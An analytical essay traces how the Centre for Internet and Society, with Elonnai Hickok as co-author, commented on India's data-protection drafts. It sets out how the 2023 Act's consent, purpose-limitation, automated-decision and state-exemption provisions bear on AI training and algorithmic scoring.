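# Elonnai Hickok on India's data-protection law and its implications for AI

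## The privacy judgment, the draft laws and Hickok's part in the debate

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (the 2023 Act) is India's first general law on how companies and public bodies may handle digital personal data. It gives rights to the person the data is about (the data principal) and puts duties on the company or public body that decides why and how to process the data (the data fiduciary). Parliament passed it in August 2023, six years after the Supreme Court declared privacy a fundamental right, and most of its duties take effect only in May 2027. Elonnai Hickok, a researcher on privacy and technology policy, spent the first half of those six years at the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), an Indian research organisation, and contributed to its three submissions on drafts of the law.

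A data-protection law governs AI because it controls what data goes into a system and how the results may be used. Machine-learning systems learn from records, many of them about people, so a rule limiting the purposes for which a company may use personal data also limits what it may train a model on. Once a model has scored a loan applicant or a welfare claimant, the same law can limit what the lender or agency does with the score and require it to tell the person. The government was considering AI when it drafted its 2019 bill. Sinha, Hickok and colleagues (2020) point out in *Comments and recommendations to the Personal Data Protection Bill 2019* that the bill's list of harms included losing a service or benefit through an "evaluative decision", and that the bill provided for a sandbox, a space with relaxed rules, for innovation in AI. Data that identifies nobody mostly falls outside such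 a law.

### Hickok and the Centre for Internet and Society

CIS is a non-profit that studies the internet and digital technology, including disability access, copyright and cybersecurity. It has worked on privacy since 2010 and was a member of Justice A. P. Shah's group of experts, a government committee that proposed principles for an Indian privacy law in 2012. Sinha (2018) mentions this role when introducing CIS to the next committee in *Submission to the Committee of Experts on a Data Protection Framework*.

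Hickok studied international development and political science at the University of Toronto. According to *Elonnai Hickok*, her speaker's biography for Privacy Conference 2018, she was then chief operating officer of the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) and led its work on privacy, surveillance and cyber security. She also co-chaired a working group on labour and the economy at the Partnership on AI, a body that brings companies and civil society together. Her CIS staff account includes items on privacy principles and a privacy law in September 2017 and January 2018, and on AI in governance and an AI policy agenda for India in April and September 2018. In a profile for A+ Alliance's *Global Directory*, Hickok describes much of her AI work as research on how regulators approach the technology.

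She had left the CIS post by November 2020, when she joined the Global Network Initiative (GNI) as an independent academic member. GNI is a forum in which companies, civil society groups, academics and investors work on human rights in technology. She had been an alternate member of its board while at CIS (Global Network Initiative, *Elonnai Hickok Joins GNI's Academic Constituency*, 2020). She was a non-resident scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, before becoming GNI's managing director, an appointment announced in September 2022 (Global Network Initiative, *GNI Welcomes New Additions to Staff*, 2022). She still held the post in December 2025, when GNI republished an interview in which she spoke of governments' "shifts toward securitization and sovereignty", especially in AI.

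### The Puttaswamy judgment and its test

In August 2017 nine judges of the Supreme Court ruled in K. S. Puttaswamy v Union of India (Puttaswamy) that the Constitution protects privacy as a fundamental right. The case began with a retired judge's challenge to Aadhaar, the government's biometric identity system. The Court based the right mainly on Article 21, which protects life and personal liberty, and treated informational privacy, a person's control over information about them, as part of that right. It also recognised an urgent need for a data-protection law.

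The state can limit the right to privacy, but under the test set out in the Puttaswamy judgment it needs a law, a legitimate aim, and means proportionate to that aim. Sinha and colleagues go through these three requirements in the 2020 comments, and each is more demanding than it looks.

"A law" means an act of Parliament, not an order from a ministry. Sinha and colleagues quote the Court's 2018 judgment on the identity system (the Aadhaar judgment), where the Court said that an encroachment on the right "cannot be sustained by an executive notification". Since Maneka Gandhi v Union of India (1978), the procedure that a statute prescribes under Article 21 has also had to be fair, just and reasonable.

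The requirement of a legitimate aim concerns the content of the law, which must be reasonable under Article 14, the constitutional guarantee against arbitrary state action. A statute that gives officials discretion should therefore contain clear and specific guidelines on how they may use that discretion.

The 2020 comments take their four-part proportionality test from Modern Dental College v State of Madhya Pradesh, a 2016 case on private medical and dental colleges. The measure must have a legitimate goal, it must be a suitable way of furthering that goal, no less restrictive alternative may be equally effective, and the effect on the person who holds the right must not be disproportionate. For example, an agency might run every claimant's bank and phone records through a model to find welfare fraud. The goal is legitimate, and the matching would presumably catch some fraud. But the scheme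 fails if checks on suspicious claims alone would catch as much, or if the harm to honest claimants is out of proportion to the money saved.

CIS also used the judgment to argue that a data law should require informed consent. In CIS's answer to the first official consultation (the white paper submission), Sinha describes informed consent as a theme common to the judges' separate opinions. Puttaswamy made privacy a positive right as well as a negative one, so the state must protect people's privacy as well as refrain from violating it. If the judges understood informational privacy as control exercised through consent, a data law that omits informed consent does not give the protection the state owes, and "could" be open to challenge in court. Sinha was responding to Indian writers who wanted to move past consent altogether, and cites one of them, Rahul Matthan, who wrote *Beyond Consent*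 for the Takshashila Institution, a think tank, in July 2017.

The reading is fair to the opinions, but it requires more than the test does. None of the three requirements mentions consent, so a statute can meet all of them and still authorise processing that nobody agreed to. CIS's own list of principles allows collection without consent "under specified circumstances". The judgment therefore supports consent as the normal rule, with exceptions that must be justified. Bhandari, Kak and colleagues (2018), who answered the same consultation, reach a similar position in *Towards a data protection framework for India*. They likewise derive consent from personal autonomy. They concede that people tire of consent requests and seldom know what they are agreeing to, but they would make companies fix this rather than drop the requirement. They would also allow other grounds for collecting data, including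 a company's legitimate purposes.

### From white paper to statute

The government had appointed an expert committee under Justice B. N. Srikrishna (the Srikrishna Committee) shortly before the ruling. In its white paper of November 2017, the committee surveyed foreign laws, gave provisional views and asked the public to respond. On 27 July 2018 it delivered a report and a full draft law, the Personal Data Protection Bill, 2018.

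The government rewrote this draft and introduced the Personal Data Protection Bill, 2019 in the Lok Sabha, the lower house, on 11 December 2019. The new version gave the government more power. It let the central government decide which further kinds of data counted as sensitive, a decision the 2018 draft had left to an independent Data Protection Authority. Sinha and colleagues also counted 25 provisions that the bill left to government rules and 19 that it left to the Authority's regulations, so much of the law's content was still undecided. A joint committee of both houses proposed extensive changes to the bill, and the government withdrew it in August 2022.

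According to Commercial Law Publishers' *Handbook on the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023*, the government introduced the replacement bill on 3 August 2023, the Lok Sabha passed it on 7 August and the upper house on 9 August, and the President assented on 11 August. The Act let the government decide when it would take effect, and in September 2025, more than two years later, the Delhi High Court (2025) heard that the government had still not set a date. The government had published draft rules on 3 January 2025, which drew 6,915 responses according to its own explainer, Press Information Bureau's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025). The final rules, and with them a timetable for the Act, followed in mid-November 2025.

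### The three CIS submissions

CIS responded to the white paper, the 2018 draft and the 2019 bill, and Hickok's credit differs between the three responses.

The white paper submission, dated 31 January 2018, is by Amber Sinha. It lists Hickok and Sunil Abraham under "inputs", not as authors, and credits three others with research assistance.

Sinha, Hickok and colleagues (2018) responded to the Srikrishna Committee's draft in *Comments and recommendations to the Personal Data Protection Bill* (the 2018 comments). The cover lists Sinha, Hickok, Shweta Mohandas and Arindrajit Basu as authors. Pranesh Prakash gave input, Pranav M. Bidare edited the text and Shreeja Sen assisted with research.

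Sinha, Hickok, Pallavi Bedi, Mohandas and Tanaya Rajwade wrote the 2020 comments, dated 20 February. Hickok is a co-author of both later documents and is listed second in each. Neither document has separate credits for individual passages, so the positions in them belong to CIS and the authors jointly.

The cover date of the 2018 comments, 28 July 2018, is too early. The committee had delivered the draft only the day before, which left too little time to write a section-by-section commentary on a bill of that size. One footnote also links to a copy of Brazil's data-protection law in a web folder for August 2018. CIS most likely finished the text in the weeks after the draft's release, as the ministry was taking comments into September. The cover date may simply be that of the bill's release.

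The authors write that the Srikrishna Committee's report cited CIS several times. The citations are evidence that the committee read CIS's work, but they do not show that it took CIS's advice.

### What is in force in December 2026

The government is bringing the 2023 Act into force in three stages. The table follows the commencement notification, G.S.R. 843(E), as reproduced on the DPDP Wiki, a compliance vendor's site.

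| Start | Sections of the 2023 Act | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | 1(2), 2, 18–26, 35, 38–43, 44(1) and 44(3) | Definitions, the Data Protection Board, power to make rules, change to the Right to Information Act |
| 13 November 2026 | 6(9) and 27(1)(d) | Registration and supervision of consent managers |
| 13 May 2027 | 3–5, the rest of 6, 7–17, the rest of 27, 28–34, 36, 37 and 44(2) | Scope, notice, consent, duties, individual rights, transfers abroad, exemptions, complaints, penalties |

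Sources differ by a day on the date of the rules. The government's explainer gives 14 November 2025, and the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas accordingly expects the last stage on 14 May 2027 in *Enforcement of the DPDP Act and notification of the DPDP Rules*.

The 2025 rules follow the same schedule. Bar and Bench's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025* lists rules 1, 2 and 17 to 21 as effective immediately, rule 4 after a year and the main compliance duties after eighteen months. Eight of the 23 rules are therefore in force in December 2026. For anyone who builds or uses AI in India, the Act's provisions on consent, purpose, state exemptions and transfers abroad have been enacted but are not yet in force. Until May 2027, the older rules under the Information Technology Act, 2000 still apply, which cover companies but not public bodies.

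CIS had asked for nearly the reverse order. Sinha proposed that notice, consent and purpose limitation (using data only for the purpose for which it was collected, or one close enough to it) should apply from the day of enactment. For the first year, the regulator would mostly correct breaches and punish only grave ones. Those duties are now due to take effect 45 months after the President's assent. The 2018 draft had included a timetable, which required the Authority to be in place within three months of the law's start, but the 2019 bill dropped it. In their 2020 comments, Sinha and colleagues warned that a law without deadlines can lose its political backing. They gave the example of the Cyber Appellate Tribunal, which India set up in 2006 and which was virtually defunct from 2011.

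The Data Protection Board, which will hear complaints and impose penalties of up to ₹250 crore (2.5 billion rupees), makes that warning look reasonable. The government established it on paper in November 2025, with four seats. A year later the government opened applications for consent managers, companies whose platforms let people give, review and withdraw their consent. An applicant must be an Indian company with a net worth of at least ₹2 crore (20 million rupees), and the Board is to assess the applications, according to Prokerala's *Personal data protection* (2026), a news agency report. But Rijo (2026) reported in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* that the government had named no members as of 15 November 2026. Verma (2026), in *DPDP Dilemma*, also wrote that the Board may not be ready, although the consent managers are.

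The government has adjusted the scheme once in 2026, through a Removal of Difficulties Order, which is used to resolve problems in a new statute. According to India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026), the order clarifies the duty to audit data and consent on behalf of children and persons with disabilities.

The Supreme Court is hearing challenges to the Act itself. One group of petitions challenges section 44(3), already in force, which rewrote the privacy exemption in the Right to Information Act, the law that lets citizens request government records. As Roy explains in *Can there be blanket ban on disclosure of personal information?*, the amendment removed the exemption's public-interest clause for personal information. The Press Information Bureau defends the change as an application of Puttaswamy and points out that section 8(2)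 of the Right to Information Act still lets an authority release information when the public interest outweighs the harm. The amendment's effect on disclosure therefore depends largely on whether officials will use that general power as readily as they used the specific one.

The Digital News Publishers Association has brought a separate case to the Court on behalf of 21 publishers, including Network18 and NDTV, according to The News Minute's *SC seeks Union govt response to media body's petition* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Data protection law challenge* (2026) reported that in late October 2026 the judges issued notice to the government, including on the publishers' request to suspend the provisions they object to. The judges listed the case for 17 November, together with the pending ones. The notice requires the government to reply but does not suspend any part of the Act.

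## Consent and purpose limitation when data is reused for AI

CIS wanted India's law to be based on consent, although it accepted that online consent often means very little. Sinha gives the reasons in the white paper submission. Privacy notices are long and complicated, and accepting one gives the company blanket permission. Websites, phones and household devices collect data all the time, so nobody could consider every request for consent. Large-scale analysis then combines scattered pieces of data into an intimate picture of a person, who may have seen no harm in any single piece.

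Language is a further obstacle to consent in India. In January 2018 Sinha claimed that about 27 per cent of Indians were illiterate or barely literate, and that only 10 per cent could read most privacy policies, which were in English, but cited no source for either figure. Even those who can read the policies may lack the legal training to understand them.

Sinha still favoured keeping consent, partly because of CIS's reading of Puttaswamy. Sinha also argued on practical grounds that proposals to discard consent are "futile without a clear and viable alternative". The submission acknowledges that asking for consent is sometimes impossible or impracticable, and that some uses benefit society enough to justify a basis other than consent.

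### Repairing consent

Most of Sinha's proposed fixes would leave individuals with less to do. The most ambitious is a consent broker, an intermediary that manages a person's permissions. It is based on the Reserve Bank of India's rules for account aggregators, licensed firms that move a customer's financial records between institutions once the customer agrees. Each person would have one broker. Brokers would compete for customers and could not take money from the companies that want the data. The 2023 Act's consent managers, which could first apply for registration in November 2026, have a similar role. In *Data Protection*, Sunil Abraham, who gave input on the submission, points out that account aggregators make consent easier to give and to harvest, but no easier to withdraw.

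Sinha also wanted standard short notices, with icons that override the small print. A company that displayed the icon for "we do not sell your data" could not sell the data even if the rest of its policy allowed it. The regulator would encourage these formats but not require them. Under privacy by default, the strictest privacy settings would apply from the moment a user signs up, and software would delete data once it had served its purpose.

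These measures would make a notice easier to understand, but they do little to address inference, because an icon cannot show users what a model will infer from a combination of records. Sinha's closest solution to this problem is the "sticky policy", a set of machine-readable conditions cryptographically bound to the data, so that each company receiving the data also receives the limits on its use.

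Sinha would let a company use data beyond what a person agreed to by relying on its "legitimate interest", a ground in European law. The company would weigh that interest against the person's reasonable expectations, the likely harm, the sensitivity of the data and the imbalance of power between them, taking account of any safeguards. It would record the result in a set format. The person could see and contest the reasoning, and have the company restrict the use until it had justified it. The regulator would step in only on appeal, since asking an outside body to judge every case would be a "logistical nightmare".

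This gives AI developers more freedom than anything else in the submission. It is also hard to reconcile with Sinha's statement that every other ground must draw its legitimacy from informed consent, because it is meant to permit uses nobody consented to.

### Whether to regulate collection or use

The main argument against purpose limitation is that much of a dataset's value in large-scale analysis comes from uses nobody could foresee when collecting it, so no notice could have named them. On this view, the law should let companies collect data freely and regulate only how they use it. Sinha found the argument in the committee's white paper and answered it with the work of Helen Nissenbaum, a privacy scholar who calls it "big data exceptionalism". The argument assumes that collection is inevitable, that nobody can predict what the data will show, that society loses out when data goes unused,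 and that rules on use are enough to prevent harm.

Sinha first disputes that free collection would benefit society as its supporters promise, through progress in health, security and the economy. A few dominant companies hold most of the data, and they have no duty to use it for such ends or to let anyone inspect what they do with it. Sinha's second objection is that nobody had a workable plan for regulating use, so dropping limits on collection would give up an existing protection for one that was only promised. Sinha proposed to build the law on consent and purpose first, and to have the regulator try out rules on use in codes for particular industries. Neither objection shows that purposes are foreseeable, so that part of the supporters' argument stands. The submission allows for it by letting companies reuse data for purposes compatible with the original one.

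In *Beyond Consent* (Takshashila Institution, 2017), Rahul Matthan had already sketched a way to regulate use. Matthan objects that consent protects the company, because once it has permission for a purpose, it bears no liability for the consequences. Matthan would give everyone inalienable rights over their data, make the company assess the risks, and hold it liable for any harm it causes, whether or not the person consented.

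Matthan explained the link to machine learning in a 2017 interview with Founding Fuel, *Consent isn't enough to protect data. We need accountability*. A person may agree separately to a fitness tracker, a shopping site and a location service without being able to judge what the three reveal together. Algorithms can also find intimate patterns in data that does not count as personal and so never required consent. Matthan gives the example of lenders who judge applicants by their phone bills and online purchases, which brings in people without bank accounts but disqualifies others who would have got a loan under the old criteria. A company whose model was biased against women would be liable even if it never intended the bias. If the data had passed through several companies, the victim could recover the full loss from any of them.

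Independent data auditors would examine how companies use data, how their algorithms work, and whether the outputs deviate from a standard norm. Matthan admitted that the auditor proposal still lacked "any level of detail", which lends some support to Sinha's complaint about missing plans.

Matthan's position had moved by February 2018. Matthan, Venkataraman and Patri (2018), in *A Data Protection Framework for India*, proposed "ConsentPlus", which keeps notice and consent for data a person supplies when signing up for a service. For data that builds up as the person uses the service, or that sensors collect, the company would be accountable only for harm, and the person would have no right to notice, consent, access or correction. Someone refused a loan would therefore have to show harm from records she has no right to see, and would depend heavily on the auditors.

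Anirudh Burman criticised the 2019 bill on different grounds in a 2020 paper for Carnegie India, a think tank. The Srikrishna Committee had concluded that "on the internet today, consent does not work", but treated this as a design fault that better rules could fix. Burman found no evidence for this view in the committee's report. Burman cited a 2011 study in which users spent a median of six seconds on a software licence and at most 8 per cent read it in full. Burman argued that longer notices and more frequent requests would overload users further, and that people who trusted the law to protect them might take less care.

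Burman also thought purpose limits were a poor fit for machine learning, because its predictions often cannot be foreseen. A bank barred from looking at applicants' Facebook activity, for example, may never find creditworthy people whom other lenders have overlooked. A country where many people lack credit might reasonably accept less privacy in exchange for more lending. Burman would therefore keep consent but drop the limits on purpose and storage. A regulator would ban specific terms it found too harmful, much as European consumer law strikes out unfair contract terms, and any other terms would be allowed if people willingly consented to them.

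Matthan and Burman both reject the CIS approach, but Matthan would hold a company liable despite the user's consent, while Burman would free it from liability because of that consent. If people spend six seconds on the terms, as Burman's own evidence suggests, their agreement is a weak reason to lift every limit that the regulator has not thought to impose. Matthan's scheme avoids this problem, but it applies only after harm has occurred, and only if someone can trace the harm to the data.

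### "Incidental" and "compatible" purposes

Section 5 of the Srikrishna Committee's 2018 draft required companies to have a clear, specific and lawful purpose for using data. It also let them use the data for any "incidental" purpose that the person would reasonably expect, given the stated purposes and the circumstances of collection.

Sinha and colleagues called this a very wide standard in the 2018 comments. They wanted the law to allow only a purpose compatible with the original one, and listed four factors for deciding:

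- how the new purpose relates to the original one;
- the context of collection, and what people would reasonably expect;
- the nature of the data and the effect of the new use on the people concerned;
- the safeguards that the data fiduciary applies.

The white paper submission had proposed a stricter burden of proof. Sinha read the GDPR as requiring a company to show only that a new use is not incompatible with the old one. Sinha wanted the company to show that the two uses are compatible, so that a doubtful case would go against it. The 2018 comments list the factors but omit this burden of proof.

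A test of this kind depends on how specifically the original purpose is stated. Sinha and colleagues therefore asked for guidance on the word "specific", under which a reader should be able to tell which processing a stated purpose covers. Without more detail, "improving users' experience", "marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research" would usually fail that standard. A company might use the first or last of these phrases to cover training a model it has not yet designed.

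The authors also wanted companies to ask for consent again before using data for a purpose they had not stated. Under the draft, users would receive periodic notices about important operations, but anyone who disliked a new use would have to accept it or give up the service. CIS wanted users to be able to refuse processing not directly related to the service and still keep using it.

Read literally, the request for new consent for every unstated purpose conflicts with the request for a compatibility test, because the test would have nothing left to permit. The comments include a proposal drawn from Daniel Solove, an American privacy scholar, that might resolve this conflict. The law would sort uses into those it forbids, those that need new consent, those that a person can stop, and those that need no consent. Compatible purposes could fall into the last two groups, but the comments do not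 state this.

The government kept the "incidental" wording in the 2019 bill, and Sinha and colleagues repeated their request in the 2020 comments.

### A bank that predicts default

Suppose a bank collects records of its customers' payments in order to run their accounts. It later trains a model on those records to predict how likely each customer is to default on a loan.

Under the 2018 draft, the bank would argue that the prediction is incidental to banking and that customers expect a bank to watch its credit risk. This argument is strong for a customer with an overdraft and weaker for someone who only has a savings account, though the bank could reply that it might offer her a loan one day. If the argument succeeds, the bank needs no new consent.

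The compatibility test asks the bank for more.

| Factor | How it applies to the bank |
|---|---|
| Relationship between the purposes | Close for a customer with an overdraft, weak for one who only saves |
| Context and expectations | Customers expect a check for missed payments, but probably not a search of their pharmacy bills for signs of trouble |
| Nature of the data and effect | Payments can reveal illness or religion, and a bad score can cost someone a loan |
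| Safeguards | Removing names before training helps, but does little for a customer whom the bank then scores individually |

Monitoring overdrafts would probably pass, but scoring every customer for future lending probably would not, especially if the bank had to prove compatibility. In the white paper submission, Sinha similarly saw no great obstacle to reusing data for statistics or science with proper safeguards, but said companies should get customers' informed consent before predicting their individual behaviour to make decisions about them. The bank might therefore study which spending patterns tend to precede default across all its accounts, but it would have to get a customer's consent before applying the result to them.

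The data's classification also matters, because the drafts required explicit consent for sensitive data, which included financial data. CIS asked in both sets of comments for the definition to name financial transactions, which would have settled whether the bank's records qualified.

Other proposals would treat the bank differently. Under ConsentPlus, payment records would count as data from the use of a service, so the bank could train its model without asking customers and would answer for any harm later. CGAP, an organisation that works on financial services for poor people, favours a test that the bank would have to meet even if its customers consented. Under the test in CGAP's *India’s Proposed Data Protection Bill Breaks from Notice and Consent*, providers may process payments, collect debts and use data in new ways that fit the original service and benefit the customer.

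Clause 14 of the 2019 bill could have let the bank reuse the data without consent. It listed credit scoring among eight "reasonable purposes" for which the regulator could waive consent, provided the processing was necessary and the regulator had weighed five considerations. In the 2020 comments, Sinha and colleagues asked the government to remove credit scoring, search engines and fraud detection from the list. They gave a reason only for fraud detection, which they thought another clause already covered. The bank example suggests a reason for removing credit scoring, since a regulation could have approved a use that CIS's purpose test would probably have stopped. Burman's point about access to credit is the best argument for keeping it, and CIS did not address that point in those comments.

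### What the 2023 Act permits

The 2023 Act contains neither the "incidental" nor the "compatible" test. In *Looking Beyond Individual Privacy*, Sukriti and Srivastava (2026) trace the Act to the idea that individuals control their data through informed consent, citing sections 4 to 6 and Rule 3 of the 2025 rules. Under section 6, consent must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and it covers only data necessary for the purpose in the notice. The Act's example is a telemedicine app that also asks for a user's phone contacts. Even if the user agrees, her consent does not cover the contacts, because the app does not need them to treat her.

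Once these provisions take effect in May 2027, they will be stricter for the bank than either test. Running accounts and predicting default are separate purposes, so the bank will need consent for the second unless it falls under section 7, which lists the "legitimate uses" that don't require consent. The list includes emergencies, court orders, some employment purposes and various functions of the state. It also covers data that a person volunteers for a stated purpose without objecting, but only for that purpose. It omits credit scoring, as CIS had asked in 2020, and does not include the general ground of legitimate interest that Sinha had proposed in 2018. Section 17 relaxes most duties for a lender checking a borrower's finances, but only after the borrower has defaulted.

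Much still depends on how the bank words its notice. It can name "training models to estimate credit risk" as a purpose from the start, and Rule 3 requires an itemised description of the data and a specific account of the service or use. But the Act does not define how specific a purpose must be, so the Data Protection Board would have to decide whether "improving our services" covers training a model. CIS's list of vague purposes would have largely answered that question.

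Companies can also keep using data that people consented to share before the Act takes effect, as long as they send a notice as soon as reasonably practicable and the person does not withdraw consent. If the person withdraws, the company must stop processing the data and erase it, unless a law requires the company to keep it. The Act has no express rule for a model already trained on the data. Because withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful, the company can probably keep the model, at least if it does not contain that person's personal data. Sinha had wanted people who opt out to be able to erase the results of processing too, with exceptions in the public interest.

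The Act gives much more latitude to developers who train on text and images from the web. Section 3 excludes personal data that the person made public, or that someone else published under a legal duty. The Act therefore allows a developer to train on a person's public blog without her consent. The exclusion does not cover a photograph of her that a friend posted on his own initiative, and software that copies millions of pages can seldom distinguish the two cases. The 2019 bill was more cautious and made the processing of publicly available data another of the "reasonable purposes" for the regulator to approve.

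Section 17 also exempts processing that is necessary for research, archiving or statistics, if it meets the standards in the 2025 rules and nobody uses the data to make a decision about a particular person. Sinha drew a similar line in 2018. The bank could rely on this exemption to study default in general, but not to score its customers. The Act does not define research or reserve it for universities, so a company developing a general-purpose language model could also claim the exemption. It would have difficulty showing that building a commercial product is research, and that the training needs personal data at all.

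## Automated decisions and exemptions for the state

Rules on consent and purpose control what goes into a model, but a person denied a loan or a food subsidy by a model may not know that software made the decision, and may have no way to get a human to review it. The GDPR addresses part of this problem. *The Srikrishna Committee Data Protection Bill and Artificial Intelligence in India* (2018), by Sinha and Hickok, explains that the GDPR lets people ask not to be subject to a decision made by software alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Companies must also tell people about such decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic involved, a duty often called the right to explanation.

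### From an opt-out to a duty to notify

The Srikrishna Committee asked in its white paper whether it was technically feasible to give people access to the logic behind automated decisions. In the white paper submission of January 2018, Sinha advised against copying the European right to explanation, "at least until it is clear how the right may be implemented". If India adopted it anyway, Sinha wanted the regulator and sectoral bodies to first write guidelines on what companies have to provide. Yet the submission's timetable includes a right to explanation among the measures due two years after enactment, so Sinha probably wanted to postpone the right rather than reject it.

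The submission also proposed an opt-out, modelled on British law, from automated "evaluative decisions", which judge a person, such as whether to lend to her. It also recommended that the law impose no "additional prohibitions or limitation" on automated processing. An opt-out is itself a limitation, so the two recommendations are consistent only if "additional" means "beyond the opt-out". Even then they fit together awkwardly, because an opt-out is little use to someone who can't find out what the software does with her data.

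Sinha's opt-out also had a gap, because it would not count a decision as automated if a human took part in it "or" meaningfully reviewed it. Read literally, this would let a lender escape the rule by having an employee press the button. *Automated Administration*, a paper on algorithms in Indian public bodies, distinguishes systems that give an official information to act on from systems that trigger the action directly. Only the second kind clearly falls under Sinha's opt-out, although the official's involvement in the first kind doesn't protect a claimant if the official always follows the software.

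In CIS's 2018 comments, Sinha and colleagues asked for something simpler. They wanted the notice that companies give people to disclose any automated decision-making, including profiling. People could then raise concerns with the company directly, which would spare the regulator some work. The 2020 comments repeat the request. Neither document would require companies to explain how a model reached its result. Both include an "explanation" as part of the right of access, but it concerns the legal ground for using the data.

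Both sets of comments also propose a right to object to processing under sections 13, 17 and 19. In the 2018 draft, these sections covered state functions and "reasonable purposes" such as credit scoring, so the right would have applied to many automated decisions. The 2020 comments kept the old section numbers, which in the 2019 bill cover employment, access and data portability. The authors presumably still meant the original grounds.

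The 2019 bill did help people see the results of profiling. As Sinha and colleagues note, it extended the definition of personal data to inferences drawn for profiling, and it let people obtain the data itself instead of the "brief summary" offered in the 2018 draft. A rejected borrower could presumably have asked for her score, though not for the reasons behind it.

### Why the committee left these rights out

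The Srikrishna Committee considered and rejected the European rights. BloombergQuint's *Key Recommendations of Srikrishna Panel Report on Data Protection* lists the right to object to solely automated decisions among those that "need not be provided". According to Sinha and Hickok, the committee thought an accountability framework would deal better with discrimination and opaque decisions. Companies that automate evaluative decisions would have to set up processes to "weed out" discrimination, and anyone who still suffered it could go to court.

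A good argument for this is that a woman who is refused a loan can't tell from her own case whether the model is biased, whereas an auditor with ten thousand applications can check whether it refuses women more often than men with the same income. The 2018 draft gave the regulator some of the powers needed to check for this. Companies would have had to assess the risks before large-scale profiling, and the regulator could have stopped the processing if it was likely to cause harm. Companies would also have had to keep data accurate, paying particular attention to whether they would use it to make decisions about people. Sinha and Hickok thought the regulator could interpret this duty as covering bias in datasets.

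But an audit for bias will seldom reveal that one applicant's file contains someone else's debt. The applicant could spot the mistake at once if she saw the file. A researcher at the Internet Democracy Project, a Delhi research group, similarly objected in Asia Times that a framework of checks cannot make a choice for a particular person in her own circumstances. The article gives the example of a teacher who loses her job through a computer system with no significant human input. The committee had also left some of the protection to the laws under which the processing takes place, such as the Aadhaar Act, which the researcher thought gave people neither transparency nor control.

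Rahul Matthan, by contrast, objected that the draft defined harm too broadly. It counted as harm any denial of a service that resulted from an evaluative decision, but Matthan (2018) argued that such a denial does no harm "so long as the result is not unfair". The definition was broad, but this mattered less than Matthan suggests, because the bill gave compensation only for harm that resulted from a violation of the law. A lender would have owed no compensation for a lawful refusal. CIS also disliked the reliance on harm, but for the opposite reason. In the 2020 comments, Sinha and colleagues argue that terms such as "discriminatory treatment" were so open to interpretation that victims would struggle to prove their case.

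### Decisions by public bodies

CIS wanted a stricter rule for the state. In January 2018, Sinha proposed that the law require public bodies' automated decisions to be "just, fair and reasonable" and to satisfy both procedural and substantive due process. This was Sinha's one exception to the advice against further limits on automated processing.

Outside the submissions, Hickok also wrote a 2018 CIS report with Arindrajit Basu, *Artificial Intelligence in the Governance Sector in India*. In their September 2018 article, Sinha and Hickok mention school programmes and police monitoring of social media among the uses that Indian authorities were discussing or introducing. They conclude that any automated processing for public functions must meet the "just, fair and reasonable" standard from the *Maneka Gandhi* case. The standard binds only the state, so it does not apply to a private lender's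 model unless a court finds the lender is performing a public function.

The 2018 draft required "fair and reasonable" processing from everyone, public or private. Sinha and Hickok doubted that this amounted to the constitutional standard. The committee's report explained the phrase in terms of people's best interests and reasonable expectations, which do not obviously include a hearing or a reasoned decision.

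Suppose a state gives subsidised grain to 100,000 households, of which 2,000 earn too much to qualify. Software compares the list with vehicle and property records. It correctly flags 1,800 of the 2,000, but it also flags 3 per cent of the 98,000 households that do qualify, often because someone in the household has the same name as a car owner. That makes 2,940 wrong flags, so about six in ten flagged households are entitled to their grain.

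Procedural due process would require the department to tell a flagged household which record counted against it and to hear its response, normally before stopping its grain. An official with the power to overrule the software would then decide and give reasons. Substantive due process concerns whether the criterion itself is reasonable. If the software treats every vehicle as a sign of wealth, a driver with an old taxi loses his grain under an unreasonable rule, even when the record is correct.

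The 2018 draft let the state process data without consent where this was "necessary" for providing a benefit under a law. The department could argue that it cannot check eligibility without comparing records, and it would probably win. In both sets of comments, Sinha and colleagues asked for "necessary and proportionate" instead. The department would then have to weigh what it saves on 1,800 households against what 2,940 others lose. Cutting off a household's grain because the software flagged it would be hard to defend, but using the same software and data to send an inspector while the grain continues might well be allowed. Adding "proportionate" would also make it harder to justify searching medical or phone records to find a few more cases.

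A court might read some of this into "necessary" anyway, but the committee's report said that processing by the state should be both necessary and proportionate. CIS was asking the drafters to put that view into the bill, which the government did not do in 2019. The government also widened the exceptions to notice to include state services and benefits, so a household might have learned of the check only when it stopped receiving grain. Sinha and colleagues objected, and wanted the regulator or the government to name the specific services that would not need consent.

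A household may also have trouble using the Right to Information Act to find out how the software works. LiveLaw's *Constitution Never Approved Algorithmic Governance* describes how the Act's exemption for commercial confidence has kept proprietary algorithms secret, even where they determine eligibility for statutory benefits.

### The security exemption in three versions

Each version of the law lets security agencies escape some or all of these duties, on steadily easier terms.

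| | 2018 draft, section 42 | 2019 bill, clause 35 | 2023 Act, section 17(2)(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Security of the state | Also sovereignty and integrity, friendly relations with foreign states, public order | Largely as in 2019 |
| Instrument | An act of Parliament, and a procedure under it | A written government order | A government notification naming the agency |
| Standard | Necessary and proportionate | "Necessary or expedient" | "In the interests of" a listed ground |
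| Duties that remain | Fair and reasonable processing, data security | None, if the order covers the whole law | None |
| Safeguards | In the authorising act | In rules to come later | None specified |

India's main intelligence agencies work without a statute of their own, so under the first version Parliament would have had to pass one before they could use the exemption. Sinha and colleagues call section 42 a first step towards defining the state's surveillance powers. But the section fell short of the committee's report, which had recommended that a district judge approve such access in advance.

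CIS argued in 2020 that clause 35 failed all three parts of the Puttaswamy test. In its view, the clause let a government order take the place of an act of Parliament and gave officials discretion without guidelines. It also exempted whole agencies rather than particular operations, so nobody could judge whether the means were proportionate.

The first of these arguments is the weakest, because the government could reply that Parliament itself would have passed clause 35 and that the order would merely apply it. The passage on executive notifications that Sinha and colleagues quote from the Aadhaar judgment is also doubtful support. They attribute it to the Court, but it appears to come from Justice D. Y. Chandrachud's dissent, in which case it does not bind other courts. Better support comes from the majority, which struck down a government circular requiring people to link their mobile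 numbers to Aadhaar, because no law backed it.

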